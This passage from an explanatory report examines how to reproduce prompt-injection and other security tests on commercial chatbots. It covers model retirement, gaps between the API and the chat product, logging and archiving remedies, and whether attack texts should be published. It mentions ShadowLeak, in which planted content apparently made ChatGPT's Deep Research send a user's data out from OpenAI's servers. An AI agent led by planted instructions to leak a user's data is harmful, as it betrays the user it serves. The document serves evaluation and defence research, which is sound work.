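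The period for checking a result can be short, as it was for ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The discoverers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the fix in September. A researcher who first read about it in September could no longer test the vulnerable version. The attack also sent the data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have had no record of the theft.

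### Why a saved model is not a saved product

A snapshot, a fixed version of a model that customers can call by name, doesn't preserve the rest of the product. For example, OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but keep it in the API. A researcher who had attacked ChatGPT when it ran GPT-5.5 in September could still send text to the model through the API. But the API doesn't recreate ChatGPT's instructions, filters, memory and interface as they were in September, so the researcher would be testing a different system.

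Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the API versions that OpenAI provides specifically for studying the chat product's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat product showed more harmful behaviour than the API. Researchers therefore can't estimate the product's behaviour by applying a standard correction to API results. The study didn't involve prompt injection, but the parts of the product missing from the API could also affect an attack.

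Snapshots don't last either. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in its own earlier measurements, which ended on 11 June 2026, were no longer available by 17 August. Medical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine, in which ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up about 66% of the models evaluated.

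### What each remedy preserves

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dated logs | The requests, answers and settings of the original runs | Any chance to run a new test |
| Archived environment | The planted page, user tasks, simulated tools and scoring program | The commercial product |
| Pinned version | The model, for as long as the provider offers it | The product's other parts |
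| Recurring tests | A series of dated results | The versions behind the earlier results |
| Researcher access to old versions | The product, if the developer has archived every part | The live web and real users of the time |

Dated logs are the easiest remedy, and researchers can keep them without anyone's permission. If a log contains every full answer, another team can apply a different judge or success rule years later. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the raw outputs were still available even though most of the models were not. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that journals and conferences require papers to report the API version, the access date and the settings that control how the model selects words. For a product, the log should also include screenshots, the account type and the region. It will still omit any filter or instruction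 that the researcher never saw.

An archived environment lets others repeat the procedure on a new product. If the archive includes an open model, they can also repeat the original test on it exactly, which would reveal faults in their own set-up. They should download the model rather than just note its name, because most of the changes that the log probability study flagged were in hosted copies of open models. Archiving also prevents many failures that AI companies don't cause. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that retired models were the only obstacle specific to language models. The others, such as missing files and poor documentation, were familiar.

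Recurring tests, such as the competitions that Gray Swan hoped to repeat every quarter, keep results current but don't help check old ones. They reveal trends only if some attacks and tasks stay the same, so each round could combine a fixed set with new attacks. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers share the cost of monitoring through community-run observatories, which would also collect the old samples needed to compare with new ones and detect whether a model has changed.

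An outsider would need access to the old version of a product to rerun an attack on it as it was. The developer would have to store the model, instructions, filters, tools and search index together, and run them where known flaws couldn't harm customers. Keeping every version would be expensive, and some versions involve private data or another company's model. A developer could more reasonably keep only the versions described in its published safety results, for perhaps two years, and give a few independent testers access to them.

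Those testers would also need to know that they had received the right version. Ristea and Mavroudis propose cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's system issues a verifiable statement of the configuration that produced an answer. Attestation would prevent a provider from quietly substituting a safer version, but it wouldn't help if nobody had saved the original.

### Publishing attacks or withholding them

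Publishing an attack's text is the easiest way to let others check it, but a working text also helps attackers. For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues compromised by publishing the test software without most of the attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They also offer to run the full benchmark for others.

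This protects users of the tested products, and the two institutes can check the results independently. Other researchers have to rely on the organisers to run the attacks. The 95 published attacks are a poor substitute because they worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models.

The case for keeping attacks secret is strongest before the developer fixes the flaw. Some of it remains after the fix, because a narrow patch may not stop slightly reworded attacks, and other companies' products may have the same weakness. But secrecy also protects developers from scrutiny. If outsiders can't see the attacks, a company can claim that a high success rate came from unrealistic tests, or that a low one was measured against strong attacks, and customers can't check either claim.

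Besides publishing their counts and scoring program, researchers can deposit the attacks with an independent body that reruns them on request and reports only how many succeeded. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of each attack on the day of the test. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small edit to the text produces a different code. The hash doesn't reveal the text if the text is long and unpredictable enough. When the researchers release the text after a year or two, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since the test.
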